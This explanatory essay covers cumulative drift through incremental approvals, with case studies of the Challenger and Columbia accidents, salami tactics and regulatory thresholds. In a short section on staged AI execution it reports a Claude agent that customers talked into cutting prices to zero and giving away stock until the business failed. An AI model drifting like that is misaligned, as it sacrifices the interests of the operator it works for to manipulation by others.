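# Cumulative drift through incremental approvals and normalization of deviance

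## How separately approved changes add up

Cumulative drift occurs when people approve changes one at a time and end up with a result they would have rejected if it had been proposed all at once. It happens in construction budgets, software projects, chemical plants, military interventions and land use, and more recently in work that AI systems do in stages under human review. Names for it in these fields include normalization of deviance, scope creep and mission creep, though their meanings differ somewhat.

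The pattern requires a sequence of changes, each of which passes a check on its own (the step test), and nobody testing the total at any point. If any of these conditions is missing, the outcome has some other explanation. If a change failed the step test and went ahead anyway, somebody broke a rule. If someone tested the total and accepted it, that person approved the outcome, however badly it turned out. The pattern can occur without anyone in the sequence being careless or dishonest.

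### A worked example

Suppose a city council approves a new library at 10 million dollars and lets the project manager accept any cost rise under 6 percent without another council vote. Over several years the contractor submits twenty requests, each for a 5 percent rise. The manager checks each request against the rule and approves it. Each rise applies to the current cost, so after n rises the library costs 10 × 1.05ⁿ million dollars. The cost passes double the original at the fifteenth rise and reaches about 26.5 million dollars, or 2.65 times the original, at the twentieth.

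The manager applied the rule correctly twenty times, but measured each rise against the cost after all earlier rises, which is called the current-state baseline. Because that baseline kept growing, 5 percent of it was a larger sum every time. The first rise was 500,000 dollars, and the twentieth was about 1.26 million, or 12.6 percent of the 10 million the council originally approved. If the manager had measured each request against that 10 million, the original baseline, the fifth request would have come to 6.1 percent and failed.

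Compounding speeds up drift but isn't necessary for it. Twenty flat rises of 500,000 dollars on a 10 million dollar budget would each pass, because each is at most 5 percent of the current budget, yet together they would double the cost. The doubling would show only if someone added up the rises. The rule sets no limit on the total, so a version that is acceptable compared with the last one may not be acceptable compared with the first.

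### What "nobody would have approved it" means

The arithmetic shows that the council never judged the total, but not that it would have refused a library at 26.5 million. That claim could mean that the council would have rejected the whole project given what it knew at the start, or that it would reject it given what it knows now, and in practice one can be true without the other.

| | Would reject the whole on what they know now | Would accept the whole on what they know now |
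|---|---|---|
| **Would have rejected it at the start** | Clear cumulative drift | Learning, or getting used to it |
| **Would have accepted it at the start** | A plan that turned out badly | Ordinary progress |

Suppose the council would have refused 26.5 million at the start, but two years in, a neighbouring town closes its own libraries and demand triples. The cost rises through the same steps and the manager signs the same approvals, but the council can defend the revision because it would have ordered the larger building from the outset had it known demand would triple. A different council might vote for 26.5 million after a full debate, then see visitor numbers halve as readers move online. It would not vote that way again, but small steps did not cause the mistake, since one large vote would have led to the same building.

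A library fits both readings of drift only if the council would have refused it then and would still refuse it now. Many real complaints about drift fit just one reading, and some of them are complaints about bad luck.

The hard cases are in the upper right of the table, where approvers now accept what they would once have refused. They may have learned something or just grown used to the figure, and their approval looks the same either way. One way to tell the difference is to imagine giving the original council every fact that has come to light since, but not the history of the twenty requests, and asking whether it would approve the total change. The council has learned if a new fact changes the answer, and has drifted if only the history could change it. Nobody can actually run this test, but a written reason for each approval makes it easier to approximate.

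A council that has already spent 20 million on a library may be right to spend another 6.5 million to finish it, even though it should never have started the project.

### Kahn and the Ithaca railway

Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell, gave an early statement of the problem in his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". He started from a local case, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells. In the 1950s a passenger railway was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or air when they could. Revenue fell short, and the line closed in May 1959. The travellers were dismayed. Each had decided only how to make one trip, which was never enough by itself to determine whether the line survived.

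Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with a large decision X equal to 100x, those hundred people would not necessarily have voted for X. Each time travelers chose the car over the train, they made the end of the train service more likely, even though they assumed the train would still be there.

Kahn also proposed a way to test whether the closure was a market failure, which was to ask everyone in the towns served how much they would pledge each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service running. If the pledges came to more than travellers were actually paying, the closure was a market failure. Kahn tried this only on himself, by introspection, so the Ithaca closure is better evidence that the mechanism can exist than that it did harm on balance.

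The ecologist William Odum applied the idea to land use in 1982. Between 1950 and 1970, hundreds of separate conversions of small tracts eliminated almost half of the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts. No one had planned this, and Odum thought the public might well have supported preserving the marshes if asked.

Unlike the library, Ithaca involved many unconnected travellers, none of whom was responsible for adding up their separate decisions. This matters for remedies because a council or project board can consider the whole question whenever it likes. Living Economics, an economics website, takes Kahn's argument to mean that someone has to offer people the feasible alternatives in one large bundle, and that only governments can do this for voters. It adds that governments often fail to do so because they lack foresight or are influenced by special interests.

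### Lindblom's defence of small steps

The opposing view predates Kahn's essay. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Charles Lindblom (1959) imagined an administrator making policy on inflation. The administrator could rank every relevant value, list every possible policy from full price control to a free market, and work out which policy achieves the most. Alternatively, the administrator could aim at level prices, consider one or two other goals such as employment, and ignore the rest for now. According to course notes from the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, Lindblom called the first approach the "root" method, which settles values before analysing options, and the second the "branch" method of successive limited comparisons, which does both together.

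Lindblom thought no one could apply the root method to a large problem. His example in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961) was the federal budget, then about 70 billion dollars. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages, and the committee hearings added many thousands more. He argued that no person or committee could make all the comparisons an overview would require, and that pressing people to try might produce worse decisions. Someone asked to weigh all defence spending against all welfare spending, he suggested, may not be calculating at all. He thought the same person could compare one proposed military programme with one proposed welfare programme, and should do that and accept whatever totals result.

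Lindblom even suggested that it might be best to let the size of the military budget emerge from decisions on particular programmes and "not raise the aggregate as an explicit problem at any time". He also thought Congress should not attempt a formal review of the whole budget, although the definition of cumulative drift treats that kind of overall review as the missing safeguard.

He expected this to go tolerably well for two reasons. First, people elsewhere in the system attend to what a given decision-maker neglects. When a president proposes a highway programme, the states and the toll-road authorities defend their interests in Congress, and years later churchmen who find too many people out driving on Sundays look for ways to counter it. Second, people discover what they want partly by choosing, so their aims change along with their policies. On this account, a country that has arrived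 somewhere its earlier leaders would have rejected has not necessarily made a mistake.

This is a serious argument, and it shows that a departure from the first plan is not always a failure. An organization that does not understand its problem is often safest making a small change, watching what happens and changing again. But the argument has gaps, some of which Lindblom pointed out. Mutual correction of this kind works only under certain conditions, which he left for later research to define. Abram Bergson of Harvard, commenting on the chapter, doubted that the method removed the need for an overview. He argued that even narrow government actions tend to have pervasive effects, and that an official cannot value those effects without some general principles. The research Lindblom hoped for came slowly. *Incrementalism*, an anniversary essay in *Public Administration Review*, found that this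 part of his work had not produced a vibrant research programme, although the journal's introduction to the essay described his 1959 article as the most cited, reprinted and downloaded in its history.

Lindblom also narrowed the dispute by conceding that people can make "gross determinations" about aggregates, though he believed they cannot fine-tune them. Recognizing that a library is at 2.65 times its budget takes only a gross determination. Anyone with the original figure and a reason to look at it can notice the overrun without a theory of social welfare. The library also lacks the protection Lindblom relied on, because one manager applies one rule and no rival interest sees the requests.

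Objections also have to come early enough to change the outcome. The Ithaca travellers objected only after the line had gone. Small steps are a good way to deal with ignorance when they can be reversed, their effects show up quickly and someone is in a position to complain.

According to the summary of Lindblom in Travelwest's transport briefing *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, an official's thinking about a matter such as urban traffic control depends heavily on knowing the steps taken so far. Outsiders lack that knowledge, and each side may find the other's reasoning unsatisfactory. The official may understand constraints that the outsider misses, but the outsider, who didn't watch the cost rise by 5 percent at a time, is more likely to be startled that it reached 26.5 million.

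### The main forms

The main forms of drift differ in whether someone divides the change on purpose and whether the standard itself moves. Normalization of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the process by which an organization comes to treat a departure from its own standard as acceptable. Nobody plans the division, and the standard moves. The process is best known from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. In salami-slicing, someone deliberately cuts a large change into pieces small enough to escape review or resistance, and the standard stays the same. Scope creep is the growth of a project's agreed work through additions, usually without matching time or money. Typically nobody plans to divide the work, and the definition of the finished job changes with each addition. Mission creep is also usually unplanned, but it changes the purpose, as an intervention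 takes on aims wider than those first authorized. Engineers in the process industry use the term creeping change when small, often unnoticed changes to a plant add up to a significant one. Nobody intends the division, and the plant gradually departs from a written standard that stays the same.

These are typical answers, and a single case can change from one form to another. A contractor who notices that small additions are easily approved may start splitting large ones into small pieces, which turns scope creep into salami-slicing.

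### Staged execution of AI plans

AI systems that carry out long tasks now often work under an arrangement with the same structure, called staged execution. The system draws up a plan, and a reviewer evaluates it before work starts. The system then works in bounded stages, stopping at each checkpoint until a reviewer approves the next stage or, after replanning, a revised plan. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes a strict version for software. A stage starts only if the user invokes it and the document from the previous stage has the required status. A reviewing agent also audits each document against a list of defects written for that stage, which serves as a step test.

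Work can pass every stage and still be wrong as a whole. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, warns that later components can accept an early error and build on it, until the result is technically coherent but wrong for its context. Agents can also drift when there are no checkpoints. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, classifies 56 of 695 cases as accumulated behavioural drift. In one case, an Anthropic Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks while customers persuaded it to make repeated concessions. It cut prices to zero, gave away stock and bought a live fish, and the business went broke.

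## Normalization of deviance: the Challenger and Columbia accidents

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, after hot gas leaked through a joint in a booster rocket. Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, after a piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. Both crews of seven died. NASA had seen both problems on earlier flights. Its managers and engineers had reviewed them repeatedly and concluded each time that the shuttle could keep flying.

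In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan found a five-step cycle in the Challenger decisions. A test or flight produced a signal of potential danger, officials formally acknowledged the increased risk, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and NASA launched the shuttle. When the shuttle returned safely, the damage that reviewers had accepted became part of what engineers called the experience base, and they compared the next damage with it.

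The main check was the Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings before every launch. The contractor certified its hardware to a project manager at a NASA centre (Level III), who reported to the shuttle programme manager in Houston (Level II) and then to headquarters (Level I). The review was a step test because participants judged whether the next flight was safe, and over the years it came to rely on a current-state baseline.

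### The O-ring record

Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings about 0.28 inches thick in each joint. The primary ring had to hold back the hot gas, the secondary ring was a backup, and putty shielded both from heat. The Rogers Commission's official 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* documents the joints' history flight by flight. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original baseline for erosion was zero.

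The first warning came before the shuttle had flown. In 1977 engineers pressurized a booster case with water and found that the joint opened by up to 0.052 inches, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also wrote two memos objecting to the joint, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The commission found no reply to either memo.

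| Flight and launch date | What inspectors found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, 12 November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring, the first in flight | Left it out of the Level I review for the next flight |
| STS 41-B, 3 February 1984 | Erosion on two primary rings, up to 0.050 inches deep at a joint between segments | Accepted the possibility of more erosion |
| STS 51-C, 24 January 1985 | Soot past the primary ring at two segment joints, and heat damage to a secondary ring for the first time | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
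| STS 51-B, 29 April 1985 | 0.171 inches of erosion on a primary ring that never sealed, and 0.032 inches on the secondary | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights |
| STS 61-A, 30 October 1985 | Soot past the primary ring at two segment joints | Left it out of the Level I review for the next flight |

The first full cycle began with STS 41-B. Thiokol filed a problem report and calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi). On 30 March 1984, Level I approved the next flight on that basis. This raised the acceptable erosion from zero to 0.090 inches, with a margin of 0.005 inches, or about 5.5 percent.

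The decision had some basis, since the laboratory test provided new evidence, which can justify changing a standard. But the test showed only how much damage a ring could take once it had sealed. It did not show why the rings were eroding or what would happen if gas got past a ring before it sealed.

On STS 51-C, which flew after the coldest weather so far, with its joints at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, gas passed an unsealed ring. Engineers called this blow-by, and it wears the rubber away much faster than a jet striking a sealed ring. Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis for the next flight and noted that low temperature made blow-by more likely. The version that reached Level I was a single page that did not mention temperature. It called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the review after STS 41-B, so an approval of erosion on a sealed ring became the precedent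 for accepting blow-by.

The appeal to redundancy was also out of date. In 1980 NASA had classed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but a backup existed. In December 1982 Marshall changed the classification to Criticality 1, which meant no backup, because tests had shown that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint opened. NASA's rules required a backup, so the joint needed a waiver, which headquarters approved on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Many managers continued to believe that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

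The damage on STS 51-B was nearly twice the predicted maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Marshall's definition required engineers to fix such a problem, or show that it would not recur, before the next flight. Mulloy told the commission that he took the constraint to mean checking whether new damage was "within our experience base". He had the authority to waive the constraint and did so for each flight.

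He attributed the damage to a ring that had been faulty from the start and said putty had hidden the leak during a pre-launch pressure check. The remedy was to raise the pressure of that check from 100 to 200 psi. But the check itself blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. At the joint between the motor and its nozzle, where this damage occurred, the share of flights with ring problems had risen from 12 percent to 56 percent when the pressure went from 50 to 100 psi. It reached 88 percent at 200 psi.

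The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint, but Challenger's leak occurred at one of the joints between segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had not imposed a constraint on those joints too, since the same kind of analysis had just failed. He answered that the secondary ring's erosion at the nozzle was new, whereas engineers had been seeing primary-ring erosion at both kinds of joint.

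In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the erosion problem in its tracking system, although a team was still looking for a fix. When the commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." A NASA entry dated 23 January 1986 listed the problem as closed. Because of that entry, which Mulloy later called an error, the review papers for Challenger's flight five days later included neither the constraint nor a waiver.

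### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol engineers in Utah learned that temperatures in Florida would fall to about 22 degrees overnight. Bench tests the previous year had given them reason to worry about the cold. At 100 degrees, a ring had kept contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50 degrees it had not recovered after ten minutes.

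The Rogers Commission reconstructed the conference call from testimony. It began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, and Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings below 53 degrees. Even though they were arguing for caution, they set the limit at the edge of past experience, choosing 53 degrees because it was the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. That flight, STS 51-C, was also the one that had alarmed them most.

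This made the recommendation easy to attack. Someone on the call pointed out that STS 61-A had also had blow-by, at 75 degrees. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had inspected the hardware, said the soot on the colder flight was far worse, but he could not quantify his concern. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Its senior manager in the room, Jerald Mason, told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. the company recommended launch.

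Lund testified that Thiokol had always needed to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". His engineers could not prove that the joint would fail. Stanley Reinartz, the Marshall shuttle manager, decided not to raise the matter with Level II. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning with its joints at about 31 degrees.

Better evidence was available that night. The managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, and found no pattern. The Rogers Commission later included the flights without damage, and found ring damage on three of the twenty flights at 66 degrees or above and on all four flights at 63 degrees or below.

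### Foam

The shuttle's original design also allowed no foam loss. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) quotes the requirement that no debris come off the critical zone of the external fuel tank, apart from material worn away by normal heating. The designers built the heat-resistant tiles on the assumption that this requirement would be met, and light pressure from a thumbnail would mark some parts of the heat shield.

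The first flight, in 1981, violated the requirement, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they "would have had a difficult time clearing Columbia for flight" if they had known about the debris in advance. Few cases of drift offer such direct evidence of whether the approvers would have accepted the result at the start.

NASA dealt with foam loss mainly by reclassifying the problem, and it calculated few limits, unlike in the O-ring case. In June 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece came off the left bipod ramp, a block of foam where the tank attaches to the shuttle. NASA declared an In-Flight Anomaly, a label that required it to resolve the problem or show that it was harmless before flying again. Managers closed the anomaly once technicians had repaired the tiles, and the closing paperwork did not address why the foam had come off.

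In June 1992 a larger piece, about 26 by 10 inches, came off the same place. One NASA office closed its anomaly by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk", while another closed its own by saying that foam loss was not a safety issue. These judgments differed because NASA defined an accepted risk as a known threat that engineers could not fully eliminate, whereas an issue with no bearing on flight safety was no threat. In 1993 managers described two more foam losses as "in-family", meaning that NASA had seen and understood such events before. Under the definition, performance outside the limits could also count as in-family if the programme approved it. This put the current-state baseline into the rules, because a violation that had happened before could count as normal.

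NASA engineers drilled vent holes in the foam to release trapped gas, and after heavy tile damage in November 1997 they tried fixes over nine flights. The fixes failed, and managers eventually closed that anomaly too as an accepted risk.

On 7 October 2002, during STS-112, a 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of the left bipod ramp came off and gouged the insulation on a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, but managers declined, the first time they had done so after a major debris event. They instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause by 5 December, although the next flight was due on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after the subsequent flight, which was Columbia's last.

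On 31 October the tank project's manager presented the case for flying. On one slide, the manager cited 112 flights without serious damage from foam, concluded that the tank was safe, with "no added risk", and wrongly claimed that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent probability that foam would stay on that area. The board later counted seven losses of foam from the left ramp in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 percent. NASA did not find two of them until the board asked it to check.

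The review papers for Columbia's mission, STS-107, did not discuss the October foam loss, because the rules required discussion only of In-Flight Anomalies. Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and 81.9 seconds later foam from the left bipod ramp struck its wing. Managers declined to request pictures of the wing from orbit. In 1988, after debris from a booster hit the shuttle Atlantis, mission control had told the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Atlantis returned with 707 marks on its tiles and one tile missing, and it may have survived only because there was a thick aluminium plate beneath that spot. Columbia was not carrying the arm, but its managers also took the strike less seriously. After fourteen more years of safe landings, they saw foam as a maintenance problem.

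### "It has flown safely, so it is safe"

The O-ring and foam reviews both relied on past success. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without loss. If the chance of loss, p, was the same on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was (1 − p)²⁴. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.117, so 24 safe flights rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only loss rates above about 12 percent per flight, a rate no one would knowingly have accepted for a crew.

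Twelve percent is an upper limit. The true rate was probably much lower, but 24 flights were too few to show how much lower. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Rogers report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. A run of 24 safe flights would happen 79 percent of the time at the engineers' figure and almost always at the managers', so the record gave hardly any reason to prefer the managers' figure. Supporting 1 in 100,000 from flight experience alone would take about 300,000 flights without a loss. By the end of Columbia's last mission, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57.

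The calculation also assumes that every flight is alike. None of the 24 had flown with joints near 31 degrees, so they provided very little evidence about that temperature. The foam slide had a similar flaw. Most of the 112 flights it cited had no known loss of bipod foam, so they could not show what a large piece would do to the wing. At the time, NASA knew of three earlier flights on which such a piece had come off. At the same confidence level, three harmless strikes are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 63 percent per strike.

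Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, raised the more basic objection that erosion was a sign the joint was not working as designed. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so he argued that it could be much worse the next time. He compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first pull of the trigger is no reason to feel safe about the second. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because erosion on STS 51-C reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman answered that a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

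Feynman found the same gradual loosening of standards in the shuttle's main engines, where turbine blades were cracking. The original rule let an engine part fly for half the time that two samples had run without failing. As cracks appeared, NASA began letting blades run for the full time at which inspectors had found the earliest crack. Then it counted only a complete break as a failure. NASA was now treating cracking as a maintenance problem rather than a safety problem, as it would later do with foam. Feynman acknowledged that the engine decision might have been correct and noted that a new blade design seemed to have stopped the cracks.

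Under his argument, past success can still be good evidence of safety if the record is long, conditions stay constant, and there are no near-failures. NASA's record was short, conditions varied, and flights kept producing near-failures, which reviewers counted as successes because the shuttle had landed.

### Did managers knowingly gamble?

Investigators broadly agree on what happened to the rings and the foam, but they disagree about why the approvals continued. The Rogers Commission mostly blamed managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and that they failed to tell their superiors or act promptly. The commission also concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice "to accommodate a major customer" and that the rising flight rate had put the whole programme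 under pressure. On this account, mid-level managers gambled. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those at the top would have launched if they had known all the facts.

In *System Effects*, her later comparison of the two accidents, Vaughan attributes the approvals to how people at NASA had come to define the risk. She rejects the idea that they knowingly gambled, and concealment cannot explain the approvals because everyone there knew about the erosion and the foam. She describes some signals as mixed, because a clean flight often followed a damaged one, and others as weak, because a strange event such as record cold seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually the signals became routine. People who had followed all the rules believed they had done everything possible for safety. Senior reviewers depended on the project teams for information and so tended to ratify their conclusions,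 a pattern Vaughan calls structural secrecy.

Her account also includes schedule pressure, but as a background condition that made continuing look reasonable. She points out that NASA always stopped flying when it saw a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct. This is evidence against the view that the agency would accept any risk to meet a launch date. It is weaker evidence against a milder version of the Rogers view, in which pressure decides the ambiguous cases. There was such pressure in late 2002, for instance, when a long delay would have kept a space station crew in orbit past its 180-day limit and made NASA miss a major construction deadline.

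Vaughan's claim that people followed the rules is largely but not entirely right. Officials with the authority to grant waivers formally did so in 1983 and 1985. But NASA's rules required project managers to report launch constraints to Level II, and the Rogers Commission found that Marshall had not done so. Marshall also did not enter the first erosion, in 1981, into its problem-tracking system.

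The Columbia accident is the best evidence for her view. After Challenger, NASA transferred or retired the managers responsible, rewrote its procedures and began recording anomalies systematically, but the pattern returned under different people. The Rogers Commission's remedies were only partly tried, however, because NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority over safety that the commission had called for.

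The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agreed with Vaughan. Its chapter comparing the accidents used "normalization of deviance" as a heading and likened the experience base to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold ever larger departures from the design. The board added that individuals were still accountable for their actions. But its support is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Vaughan worked on its staff as a researcher and writer and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote that chapter.

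The chapter also wrongly describes NASA as demoting the booster joint from Criticality 1 to 1R as part of a general downgrading of risk, which makes the two histories look more alike than they were. The dated lists in the Rogers report show the opposite change, from 1R in 1980 to 1 in 1982. NASA's formal rating of the joint became stricter while its reviewers were becoming more tolerant of damage, so the official ratings alone would not have revealed the drift.

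### Is it only hindsight?

Engineers have to accept some departures from a design, or no experimental vehicle would ever fly. Every shuttle mission had many anomalies, most of which did not destroy anything. If people use the term "normalization of deviance" only after a disaster, it may just be a name for a reasonable judgment that turned out badly. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made this point against Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette, which it thought was "only possible in hindsight". A person playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff did not see the risk that way.

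A fair test would count all the anomalies that NASA accepted in the same way and how many of them led to serious harm. Without that count, nobody can say how reliably normalization predicts serious harm. Some accepted anomalies turn out well. The turbine blade cracks that Feynman described, for example, seem to have been fixed before they caused an accident.

The main criticisms in the O-ring case, however, predate the accident, so hindsight is a poor explanation for them. Ray had called the design unacceptable in 1977. On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that Thiokol had "mistakenly accepted" flying without fear of failure while it looked for a fix. He warned that the company could lose a flight if it did not act immediately. The erosion on STS 51-B had also exceeded the limit NASA was using to justify flight, and this could be seen in June 1985.

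The objection is stronger for foam. The board found no series of increasingly worried memos like those Thiokol's engineers had written, and even after the accident the shuttle programme manager doubted that foam had caused it. But the requirement that the tank shed no debris was written down before the first launch, and after more than a hundred flights NASA had neither met it nor formally replaced it.

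## Salami-slicing: dividing a change to avoid review

Salami-slicing requires someone who intends the whole change from the start, and a threshold below which a change does not trigger review or resistance. The intention distinguishes it from ordinary drift, as at NASA, where nobody set out to fly shuttles with eroded O-rings. Dividing the change helps avoid scrutiny only if there is a threshold, which may be a written number, such as the 6 percent limit in the library example, or the point at which opponents would start to fight back.

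### Rákosi and the Smallholders' Party

The phrase "salami-slicing" comes from Hungarian politics after the Second World War. In the election of November 1945, the Communists won 17 percent of the vote and the Smallholders' Party 56 percent. Within three years the Communists had broken up or absorbed their main rivals. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, described the method in *How we took over Hungary* (1952), a speech at a party training course.

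Rákosi said the Communist party had carefully measured likely reactions and begun with modest demands, so that its opponents would not join forces. It first asked only for government control of the banks, and later for the nationalization of the largest ones. In industry it started with the mines, then moved on to machine factories and foundries, in four or five phases over several years. The Communists used the same approach against the Smallholders. In March 1946, after more than 40,000 workers demonstrated in Budapest, the Smallholders expelled 21 of their own deputies. More expulsions followed, and Rákosi said the Communists called this work "Salami Tactics". Time's *Hungary*, a 1952 report on the speech, quotes a wider definition, "demanding a little more each day, like cutting up a salami", which is closer to what people mean by the phrase now.

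The Communists also hid their final aim, a dictatorship of the proletariat. Rákosi said that in 1945 they discussed it only in party meetings, because it would have alarmed their coalition partners.

Small steps alone do not explain the takeover, because the Soviet army was in the country and the Communists held the Interior Ministry and the state security service. Rákosi was also speaking after he had won, and may have made the plan sound tidier than it was. The image was already in use before 1952. Popik's *Salami Tactics* reproduces an *Oxford English Dictionary* entry that includes a line from June 1947, in which people in Budapest remark that Rákosi "has eaten the last of the salami".

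### Why small violations are hard to resist

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why people who could stop a whole change often fail to stop its pieces in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. His example is a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, then stands up, with no more of him in the water than before. He wades, then goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because he walks back and forth. Soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

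Schelling thought most commitments have this weakness, because nobody can define them in exact detail and enforcing them against trivial breaches would be out of proportion. A country that has promised to defend a border will not start a war when a few drunken soldiers wander across it. The commitment therefore does not operate below some threshold, and often nobody knows quite where that threshold is.

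An adversary can probe to find out what a defender will tolerate. It stops a convoy or flies over a border, and if it meets resistance, it says the incident was an accident. If nobody objects, it repeats or enlarges the operation and treats the first incident as a precedent. Each time, the defender has to decide whether one small violation is worth a fight, although the whole series is at stake. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) models a state's decision to expand in this way. The tactic appeals more when retaliation would be costly, when the victim is unlikely to reverse the gain, and when the expanding state can undercut fears that it will take more, since a defender who foresaw the total might fight over the first slice.

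The tactic can fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had used it in Cuba for a long time without realizing that American tolerance had a limit. He also suggested that countries that cannot credibly promise to answer every small breach could defend themselves by getting a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. The library's manager could do something similar by sending one request in ten, chosen at random, to the full council. A contractor with a single request would then face a 10 percent chance of council review, while one who needed twenty would face an 88 percent chance of at least one review. This would help only if the council looked at the running total as well as the current request.

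### Project splitting in Irish environmental law

Environmental law often uses written thresholds, which makes slicing easier to see. A 1985 European directive required an environmental impact assessment before governments approved projects likely to have significant effects. For some types of project, each country could set its own thresholds. Ireland required an assessment only for new forests above 70 hectares, land reclamation above 100 hectares and peat extraction above 50 hectares. The European Commission challenged these figures in the European Court of Justice and won (*Commission of the European Communities v Ireland*, 1999).

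The court's first ground was that Ireland had considered only the size of projects, although even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. The second was that Ireland had failed to make sure that developers could not avoid the law by splitting projects. If a country ignores cumulative effects, the court reasoned, every project of a certain type may escape assessment even when the projects together are likely to do significant harm.

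In the Burren, a limestone region in County Clare, a survey found 59 new reclamation sites totalling 256 hectares. The sites averaged about 4 hectares each, below the 100-hectare threshold for assessment. Farmers and contractors had bulldozed limestone pavement and destroyed archaeological remains without any assessment. Ireland replied that the area was insignificant because the Burren covers about 30,000 hectares, but the court found that the clearances, considered together, were likely to have significant effects. At Clonfinane Bog, a company began extracting peat in 1994 on an area below the 50-hectare threshold. By 1996, when someone first asked whether the work needed an assessment, it covered more than 50 hectares.

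Ireland's forestry rule counted adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, which stopped one developer from planting a large forest in annual pieces. But it did not add up planting by different developers. Pettigo Plateau, one of the bogs in the case, covers about 2,097 hectares, so thirty developers planting 69.9 hectares each could have covered all of it without an assessment, even if none of them intended that result.

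Ireland also argued that the European Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. The European Court of Justice held that no such proof was necessary, because the fault lay in the wording of the legislation. It added that the directive aimed to prevent environmental harm at its source, so waiting for harm before acting would make even less sense. The court faulted Ireland's rules for permitting splitting, but did not find that any particular developer had split a project.

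The European Commission argued that intensive sheep grazing was seriously degrading 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. The court agreed that sheep farming had grown without restraint, but the Commission lost on this point because the court was not persuaded that sheep farming counted as a "project" under the directive. If each farmer adds a few animals and no addition counts as a project, a rule that considers the combined effect of projects does not cover the total increase.

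### Serial company acquisitions

A company can gain market power through purchases that are each too small for a regulator to examine. The Australian Treasury's *Merger reform for a more competitive economy* (2024) gave the example of Petstock, which became the country's second-largest specialty pet supplies chain by making many small acquisitions.

Since 1 January 2026, companies in Australia have had to notify the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) of acquisitions above certain thresholds and wait for its approval. According to the ACCC's *About thresholds and exemptions*, a company must normally notify a deal if the parties have combined Australian revenue of at least 200 million Australian dollars and the target has at least 50 million. If the buyer has revenue of 500 million or more, the target's threshold falls to 10 million. A separate test adds up the revenue of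 businesses the buyer has acquired over the past three years in the same or substitutable goods or services. The buyer must notify when this total reaches 50 million, or 10 million if its own revenue is at least 500 million.

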